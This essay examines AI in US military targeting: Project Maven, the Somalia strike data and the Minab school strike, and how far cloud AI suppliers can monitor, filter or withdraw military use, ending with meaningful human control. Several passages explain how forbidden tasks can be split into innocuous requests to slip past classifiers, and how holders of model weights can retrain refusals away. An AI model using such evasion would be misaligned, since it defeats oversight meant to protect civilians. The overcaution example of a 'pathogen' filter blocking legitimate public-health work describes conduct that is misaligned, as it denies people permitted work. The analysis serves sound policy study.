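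Google was Maven's first big technology partner. It pulled out in 2018 after protests about its involvement in AI targeting, and the data company Palantir stepped in, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the program that shows staff what the models have found alongside intelligence from other sources.

Suppose a drone films a road at night. A model marks a vehicle, and the Smart System puts the mark on a map with other reports about the area. An analyst decides whether the vehicle is worth pursuing. If it is, staff can plan a strike in the same program by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Under US procedures, people still validate the target, give legal advice and approve the strike, and a crew launches the weapon.

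The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from exercises of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's case study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people using the Smart System had matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 people and was reputed to be the most efficient in recent US history.

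This remarkable figure compares an exercise with a war. It also measures how much work the cell did, not how many targets it got right. The 20 people presumably don't include everyone who collected the intelligence, labelled the training images or maintained the software. If both cells handled the same number of targets in the same time, staff time per target fell by 99 per cent. Software can replace much of that time, but some of the 2,000 were probably checking each other's work.

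### A vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer called Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo.

Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on.

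On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a person decided it was a threat. Without the detection, that person might never have faced that decision, and the three men might have driven home. But a helicopter crew could also have noticed the men without the software.

The same detection could have saved American lives if the vehicle had been carrying gunmen to the compound. Whether a tool like this protects or endangers civilians depends on what people do after it detects something. A commander during a raid had little time to find out who was in the vehicle.

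### Strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017

US special forces received Maven's software at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

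| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 extra deaths came from the increase in average deaths per strike. One aim of Maven is to find more targets faster, so strikes would be expected to increase if the software worked as intended.

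One would also expect this from the change in US rules. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explains that this removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting principles, but it does not mention Maven as a cause.

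The dates make the two explanations hard to separate. The "before" period began in December 2015, so roughly the first 15 of its 24 months fell under the stricter rules, while the whole "after" period fell under the looser ones. Even without Maven, comparing the periods before and after December 2017 would probably have shown an increase.

The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes reportedly harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of the 153 later ones. With numbers this small, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

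Shabibi acknowledges most of this. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version of the analysis for The Intercept, mainly concludes that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is more modest than its headline. This fairly answers people who present greater precision as an established benefit, but the data can't rule out a benefit either. Deaths per strike might have risen even more under the looser rules without the software.

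Manson's book also reports that the first generation of Maven's models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. According to Bot Mutiny, a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

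A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same country and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could supply the data, and it rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after about a month. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, puts it at more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

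Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (which runs US operations in the Middle East), said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that these had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to the news aggregator Particle News. In May, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, credited AI with getting intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. That use of AI is for warning crews about threats, not nominating targets.

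*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration defended one of Elon Musk's data centres in a lawsuit by saying that the military had used Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran. "Enable" could mean anything from summarising reports to ranking targets.

Most public information about Claude comes from the press and unnamed officials. Brennan describes it as an extra "reasoning layer" inside Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

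These descriptions may be closer than they sound. Suppose Claude reads 50 reports and marks a compound as a point of interest, and an officer then nominates it as a target. One reporter could write that Claude suggested the target and another that the officer created it. The difference would matter if officers nominated nearly everything Claude marked, but no published figure shows how often they did.

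Software did not necessarily discover all 1,000 places that day. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that US officials had been developing targets in Iran for years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Many of the first strikes were probably planned, like the warehouse strike in the first example. Software could still have affected them by ranking the list, matching weapons to targets and letting staff process far more files at once.

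Faster targeting software did not produce a quick victory, and the fighting was still going on in November. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The school in Minab

On the first day, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing began, according to an Iranian governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security reports that three strikes hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second strike hit that room.

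The death toll remains uncertain. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, and The Philadelphia Inquirer gives at least 175. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 182, including 168 children. Any of these numbers would make the strike one of the deadliest US attacks on civilians since the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

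The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites. By the time of the attack, the school had a website and was active on social media.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used those data to create the coordinates without checking the data against current images. The missiles were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which Navy ships can launch from hundreds of miles away. If the reports are right, the missiles hit the building that people had chosen, but those people were mistaken about what it was.

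*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's summary of an American press report, says that commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US government analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

### Whether Maven failed to warn or people ignored it

Accounts differ on how the software handled the old data. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for reasons of "expediency". The sources said the Pentagon's target-development software contained these warnings and that ignoring them had directly contributed to the strike.

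In September, according to CCTV, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. In research on automation bias, that would count as an error of omission.

Both accounts could be true. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from the one staff were watching, or they may have shown only that a file was old, with no mention of a school. If staff saw hundreds of such alerts, they may have stopped reading them. But the two accounts imply different remedies. If Maven showed no warning, connecting the databases might have prevented the strike. If officers saw a warning and went ahead, they needed more time, or a rule against approving a target until someone had re-verified it.

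CCTV reports that a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. That is a reasonable position about a database that a government agency maintains, but it means that staff may have been relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think it was supposed to perform.

Other accounts do not blame AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a human one common in war. Sources told Semafor much the same. Analysts who specialise in comparing satellite images could have spotted the new wall and the school's separate entrance, but military experts did not know whether anyone had asked them to. Lawfare argues that the real fault is the Pentagon's "deeply flawed" process for choosing targets, with or without AI.

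These arguments are strongest against the theory that a language model invented the target. No public evidence shows that Claude or any other model proposed the school, and an outdated label can lead to a deadly strike without any AI. The arguments are weaker against the later reports, which could be true even if Maven worked as intended, because staff can rely too much on software that works properly.

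The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything for the strike on an Iranian school, despite headlines saying it blamed AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased review that reportedly listed outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff alongside reliance on Maven. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, attributes the findings to a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the review.

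### The unpublished inquiry

Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he wasn't sure who was responsible, and later said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. By 11 March, reporters had learned that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The next day, in a letter quoted by Air Force Times, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target.

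Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is plausible, given the 2019 note, but the Pentagon could have published its basic conclusion about who fired the missiles much sooner. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck.

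In July, lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them as of 26 November, according to O'Connor, and there is no public sign that it did so in early December.

Central Command has already tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A program that compares old and new images of every proposed target could well have detected a football pitch beside a supposed naval building, and more cheaply than an analyst could. But it would help only if staff had to investigate its warnings, and CNN's sources say that staff ignored the warnings they already had.

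Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up the same errors.

During its investigation, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its funding and extend its use across the military. Hudson contrasts this with the "error budget" used by software engineers, who stop releasing new versions of a service when it fails more often than its managers have agreed to tolerate, until they understand the problem. A military at war can't easily suspend its main targeting software, but it could suspend the use of files older than a certain date.

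### Human approval of a remote system's output

Based on the public evidence, the Minab strike would not have broken a cloud-only rule. Staff used Maven at their headquarters, no AI model on the missile chose the building, and people approved the strikes, according to Cooper. The strike resembles system C, in which an officer sees a model's output and presses a button, though nobody has said how long the review of this target took or what the reviewers saw.

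Human approval protects people in a building only if someone involved has a reason to doubt the file. The commander could have refused the target, as the third premise requires, but a person looking at an old label and old images would have seen a naval building. Semafor makes a similar point about reviewers who had only outdated information. A recent photograph would have been much more useful than another approval based on the same file.

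The number of targets also matters. Suppose one file in 200 has an outdated label that hides a civilian building. A staff that strikes 20 places a day would hit such a building about once every ten days. A staff that strikes 1,000 would hit five on the first day, before anyone could learn from the first mistake. (The rate is invented, and nobody has published a real one.)

A remote system was well placed to prevent this strike, because a data centre could have searched many databases at once, including the one with the analyst's 2019 note, while a computer on a missile could carry only what someone had loaded before launch. The Pentagon had the central software but had not connected all the records.

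Several of the remaining questions have answers that may exist in the military's own files.

| Question | Public evidence | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did software propose the building, or was it on an older list? | The coordinates reportedly came from old Defense Intelligence Agency data | The history of the target's entry in Maven |
| Did software warn the staff? | CNN's sources say officials ignored alerts; later accounts say staff expected Maven to flag problems | The log of alerts, and who dismissed them |
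| Did Claude process the file? | Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause | The requests staff sent to the model, and its answers |
| How many other targets relied on old intelligence? | None | The date of the latest image in each target's file |

Some of these records may be incomplete. Airwars reported in March 2026 that the US military has no way of knowing whether specific strikes used AI. Airwars had been investigating US strikes in February 2024 that killed Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi, a student. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, had said the military was using computer vision during that period "to identify where there might be threats". Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military later acknowledged Al-Rawi's death and sent his family a letter of condolence.

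Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. If the military did not keep that information for the strikes on Iran, publishing the Minab inquiry could explain one attack, but nobody could compare civilian harm from strikes that used AI with harm from strikes that did not.

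## What a supplier can see and stop through the cloud

The company that runs an AI model might record which strikes used it, even if the US military doesn't. When an analyst asks a cloud model about a building, the server can keep a copy of the question and the answer. Software on a drone can keep a log too, but the log may be destroyed with the drone, and nobody can update the software while the link is down.

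The fourth premise, that a supplier running the model in the cloud can detect and stop forbidden use, relies on this difference. This premise is the best argument for cloud deployment because it could apply even to a model that only recommends targets. The supplier could log what people ask, update its filters, refuse requests and withdraw the service. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* points out that cloud networks can run automated decision-making systems but are also easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. However, the supplier may not be the one who can cut them off.

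### What each power needs on a classified network

On its ordinary commercial service, an AI company controls the software that receives each request, so it can store the request for its staff or another program to read. On a classified network, the log is secret, so an employee needs a security clearance, an account on the network and permission to read what officers have typed. An engineer who finds a forbidden use there can't lawfully describe the classified details to a chief executive who lacks a clearance.

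Updating a filter is also harder on a closed network, because somebody has to carry the new version across and the network's owner has to agree to install it. If a supplier learns on Monday that officers are getting round a filter, the correction might arrive on Friday, or never if the owner prefers the old version.

Of a supplier's safeguards, refusals require the least access to the model once it is in use. A company can train its model to decline certain requests, and the model will then tend to decline them whether or not anyone is monitoring it, even on a drone. But anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it until it stops refusing. Keeping the weights on servers that the military can't access prevents this, which is a real advantage of the cloud.

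To withdraw the service, a supplier needs either a technical means of switching it off or a contract that obliges someone else to switch it off. OpenAI has said it could terminate its contract, but it has not said whether it could also switch off the model.

### Anthropic's account of its own deployment

The lawsuits over Claude's exclusion have produced the most detailed public account of a supplier's powers on the classified networks. The government argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, told a judge that the company might "manipulate the software" if it objected to what the military was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

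WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) describes a court filing in which Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the company had no back door or remote "kill switch" for Claude. He wrote that Anthropic staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable the model during an operation, or read the prompts that military users entered. The company could supply updates only if both the government and the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approved. In April, Anthropic also told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not see how Claude was used once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand (Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026)).

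The table compares this with what OpenAI says about its own arrangement.

| Power | OpenAI's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Log use | Can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines | Cannot see prompts |
| Update filters | Runs and updates its own classifiers | Needs approval from the government and the cloud provider |
| Refuse requests | Has "full discretion" over its safety stack | Cannot alter the model's behaviour during operations |
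| Withdraw service | Could terminate the contract after a violation | Has no means of switching Claude off |

Anthropic had reason to claim little control because it was answering a charge of possible sabotage, while OpenAI had reason to claim a lot because it was answering critics who feared autonomous weapons. Anthropic's account deserves more weight because the company gave it to a court and included more technical detail. OpenAI may well have negotiated better access, but it hasn't explained how its staff would read requests or install a new filter on a network that the Pentagon controls.

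The Pentagon also told the court that it was working with cloud providers to ensure that Anthropic's leaders couldn't change Claude on their own. It may therefore be reluctant to let other suppliers change their filters during a war.

If Ramasamy is right, the fourth premise was largely false for Claude, even though the model ran in the cloud. Any refusals Anthropic had trained into it would still have worked, but the company could not have watched for misuse or stopped it. Running a model in a data centre, unlike running it on a drone without a connection, makes supervision possible, but whether the supplier does the supervising depends on who operates the servers and what the contract allows.

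### What a filter can recognise

Even a supplier with full access to the requests would have trouble enforcing a rule about human control. Systems B and C from the earlier example use the same model, but B sends the warehouse's coordinates to a launcher that fires automatically, while C sends them to an officer's screen. Both systems can send the model the same request and get the same answer, so a filter that processes only requests and answers can't distinguish the autonomous weapon from the decision-support system.

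A person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations made the same point to Field (2026), in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*. The source said classifiers couldn't show whether a human had reviewed a model's decision to attack a target before the strike, or whether a request to summarise an American's social media posts was a one-off or part of a mass surveillance programme.

The Pentagon could send the supplier a record of each approval, including who gave it, how long they took and which images they opened. The supplier could then spot an officer who approved every strike in four seconds. But it would have to rely on the Pentagon's own records, and the Pentagon would have to share operational details of every strike with a company.

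Users can also split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. They might use one request to find which buildings had long trucks outside at night, another to sort the list, and a third to convert the addresses into the format a launcher accepts. None of these requests needs to mention a weapon. Users may do this without meaning to deceive the filter, since programmers often divide work this way for convenience.

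The number of requests creates a further problem. Suppose military users send 100,000 a day, of which 100 break the supplier's terms. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If cleared staff spend five minutes on each alarm, the work will take about 91 hours a day, enough to occupy 11 people for eight hours each. If the filter instead blocks everything it flags, it will stop 999 legitimate requests a day, and some of those may be urgent. (The numbers are invented.)

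OpenAI hasn't said how many cleared staff it will provide. The Intercept noted that the company had not explained how its experts could oversee a department with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees.

A cruder filter that blocked every request to nominate or rank targets would be more reliable. It would stop the model's part in both B and C, though it would also block work that the contract allows.

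### OpenAI's replies

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, says critics wrongly assume that a single contract clause is all that prevents misuse. In a LinkedIn post quoted in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026), she summarised the Pentagon's position as "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want". She wrote that the Pentagon would not accept a company trying to govern its operational decisions through usage policies. She thinks technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses.

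She has a point. Lawyers can argue for months about what "independently" means in a contract, but if the model refuses an officer's request, the officer has to find another way to do the work. A trained refusal also works when the supplier knows nothing about the operation, which matters a great deal if OpenAI's view of the network is as limited as Anthropic says its own was.

Field's source, however, said that OpenAI's classifiers wouldn't be allowed to block an action the government had determined to be legal. Mulligan was defending a deal she had worked on, while the source is anonymous and may not have seen the final contract. The contract's "all lawful purposes" clause doesn't settle which account is right, because a contract can permit a use without guaranteeing that the product will perform it.

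Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter at a staff meeting on 3 March. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees, according to an unnamed person quoted in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He reportedly said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on how to apply the technology but didn't want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. OpenAI declined to comment. Altman's remark is consistent with Mulligan's post if OpenAI decides in advance how the model behaves but has no say over individual strikes.

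It is also unclear how much the military's version of the model refuses. In mid-February, Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified work with the Pentagon. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would not provide "guardrails off" models for the classified networks. Both statements can be true, since a model for soldiers has to discuss weapons that a public chatbot might avoid, but OpenAI hasn't published a list of what the model still refuses.

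### The released contract papers

The contract papers The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit raise the same question. One version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company had "never agreed" to such wording. He said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, which had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version, but a few hours later told The Intercept to disregard this because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

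According to a Chinese summary of the affair, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss later said that the phrase was not in any current contract with OpenAI. His denial is narrower than Evans's because it would still be true if the phrase had been in force for three weeks in February, until the two sides amended the contract for classified networks on the 27th. Evans's version rules that out, and the public evidence can't show which of them is right.

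Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the Pentagon did ask for a model that would rarely refuse. That is hard to reconcile with another line in Mulligan's post, that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", unless she meant only its final position. An army has a legitimate reason to want few refusals, since a model that refuses to summarise a report because it mentions a bomb is useless to it. But that goal would also discourage OpenAI from adding the broad filter that could keep its model from being used to nominate targets.

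The 27 February amendment covers the classified networks. The Intercept reports that it allows OpenAI to place engineers in combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region, to help government staff use the system. These engineers could work close to targeting staff, but their job is to make the model useful to the customer, so they may not be good inspectors.

The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, though their agreements for classified networks were still missing in September. OpenAI may therefore have won some right of oversight that its rivals lack, but the heading alone doesn't show whether the company oversees the Pentagon's use of the model or the Pentagon oversees the company's system.

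The Intercept's account of the papers mentions no cloud-only clause or ban on edge devices, and neither appears in the contract language that OpenAI quotes in its post. "Cloud-only" is the company's own description, although it also refers to "the cloud deployment surface covered in our contract". That phrase suggests that the contract covers only a cloud service, which is weaker than a ban on edge devices. Under such a contract, the Pentagon would need a new agreement to put one of these models on a drone, and OpenAI could accept or refuse.

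### How suppliers have found out what their customers were doing

Microsoft's dealings with Israel are the clearest case of a cloud company withdrawing services from a military customer. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. That August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes.

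Microsoft then ordered a new review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that the reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, without opening the customer's files. They had found support for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access, partly because of its privacy promises to customers.

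Microsoft could see beforehand how much storage its customer was buying and where, but it had promised not to look at what was inside. It learned the purpose from journalists. It withdrew the service about seven weeks after the first report, but the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the story. Microsoft showed that a supplier can stop serving a military unit, which would have been much harder with software on the unit's own machines, but this did not necessarily stop the surveillance.

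An AI company may be able to see more of what customers do on its ordinary service than a storage company can. CBS News reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, a user linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to target US naval forces. To report this, Anthropic must have known something about who the user was and what they were asking for. The case is good evidence that a supplier can detect attempts to use its cloud service for military targeting, though we can't tell from it how many other attempts went unnoticed. It is much less relevant to the Pentagon's classified networks, where Anthropic says it can't read prompts.

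Anthropic seems to have known less about its authorised military customer than about this hostile one. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the company reportedly asked how its technology had been used in the operation, though it denies discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab school strike. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal had by then reported that Central Command was using Claude in the war for purposes including "target identification".

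Amodei's answer fits Ramasamy's description of a company without access to the prompts. But if officers did ask Claude about the school, their requests may still be on a classified server, where the Pentagon, but not Anthropic, could look them up.

### The objection to a private veto

Many people would not want Anthropic or OpenAI to be able to stop a strike. Field reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces. Government lawyers argued in court that the Pentagon did not have to tolerate the risk that a supplier would jeopardise critical systems at a pivotal moment.

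This objection is stronger against a cloud service than against an ordinary weapon. A missile manufacturer can decline to build a missile, but it has no say once the military has taken delivery. A cloud supplier might be able to withdraw its service at any point in a war, and voters can't remove its executives if they use that power badly. Withdrawal could also harm civilians. If a headquarters lost the software that checked its targets for clinics and schools, it would still have the target list and might carry on without the check.

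The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, calls built-in controls a "crude instrument" and says that Claude's restriction on the word "pathogen" interfered with legitimate work at the US public health agency, the CDC. A similar filter for military use might block a lawyer who asked whether a hospital was on the no-strike list. But the group also argues that companies understand their own systems in the most detail and often notice the risks sooner than governments do. It wants laws that protect companies from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands.

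Neither company has publicly asked for a veto over individual strikes. According to WIRED, Anthropic offered a contract clause on 4 March stating that its licence did not confer "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision‑making". It wanted limits on whole categories of use, agreed in advance. Such limits are easier to defend than a switch that an executive could use during a battle, because the Pentagon would know about them before relying on the model and could test the refusals or choose another supplier.

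This view helps explain why the Pentagon apparently accepted OpenAI's terms. If the Pentagon can accept predictable refusals but not sudden changes, it could grant OpenAI "full discretion" over a model's training and still insist on approving each update to the filters. OpenAI's published account would then be accurate in a narrow sense, but there would be less reason to believe that the company can respond to new kinds of misuse.

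A supplier could supervise without having a veto by preserving the logs and passing suspicious cases to the Pentagon's inspector general or to the congressional committees that oversee the military, which have staff with security clearances and a legal right to ask questions. They could then find out whether anyone had reviewed the warehouse before the missile hit it. OpenAI's published terms don't provide for this arrangement.

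A supplier's refusal also matters only while the military has no good substitute. In February, an official admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. By September, the Pentagon said it had moved most of that work to rivals. According to DW, the companies it signed up in May for its classified networks included Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. The Pentagon could run an open model on its own servers and retrain it to refuse less. The model would still be in the cloud, but its maker could not monitor how officers used it or withdraw it.

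## Where human judgment over a strike can sit

The military itself has to ensure, through its orders, its staffing and the information it puts on the screen, that an officer exercises judgment rather than just pressing a button. Neither a model's location nor its supplier can guarantee this. The third premise, that a person who receives advice still decides, is true in a useful sense only if that person could realistically have decided differently.

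Lawyers and philosophers have studied this problem mainly for autonomous weapons, under the name "meaningful human control". In September 2025, 42 states backed that standard in a joint statement at the Geneva talks, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both affect the human role in targeting decisions, so the standard is worth applying to software that only makes recommendations.

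### What makes control meaningful

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, people control an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and they would have responded to a good reason to act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions, tracking and tracing, for a system that includes the software and the people and procedures around it.

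Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. One way to test this is to change a fact. Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example holds fertiliser instead of missiles, or a displaced family has moved in. If the software would still nominate the warehouse and the officer would still approve the strike, the system fails. An officer who reliably catches the software's mistake is enough for the system as a whole to pass.

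Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does. A large organisation can easily fail this condition by splitting the two between different people. The engineer may know that the model confuses farm stores with missile stores but regard the strike as the military's business, while the officer may accept responsibility for the strike without knowing about the model's weakness.

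Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and able to press the button without having the information or the options to affect the outcome. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, goes further and wants the Pentagon to stop using the phrase. DiNapoli points out that it sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement, and that whether someone is in the loop depends on which process is meant. Drivers who use adaptive cruise control are in the loop if the process is driving the car, but are only supervising if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

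The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof studied how militaries choose targets in practice and argued in 2019 that human control is spread across the whole process. A pilot who releases a guided bomb through cloud cover may never see the building, so much of the control lies with the people who chose the target, the weapon and the time. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly describes a hierarchy and a chain of decisions, and proposes replacing the term "control" with "command".

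Ekelhof's description fits the targeting manuals well. The danger is that everyone in the chain may assume somebody else checked the building. Spreading control over ten people helps only if at least one of them can find out about the fertiliser.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds that legal duties in an attack belong to people, and that software should help them make decisions without replacing their judgment. A contributor to the ICRC's blog warns that people cannot properly understand how systems that propose military objectives reach their answers. This is a particular problem for tracing, but an officer can often check whether an answer is right without knowing how the software produced it, for example by looking at a current photograph of sacks being unloaded.

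Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the reasons on each side of a decision may not add up to one best choice. Better software can't remove this difficulty. Proportionality seems to be a good example. If destroying a warehouse would stop some missile fire and probably kill six civilians, two careful commanders could disagree about whether to strike even if both read the facts correctly. A system that gives the officer a single recommendation hides that there was a choice to make.

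### Blame without control

Putting a person at the end of the process can also give the organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even if they had little control over what happened.

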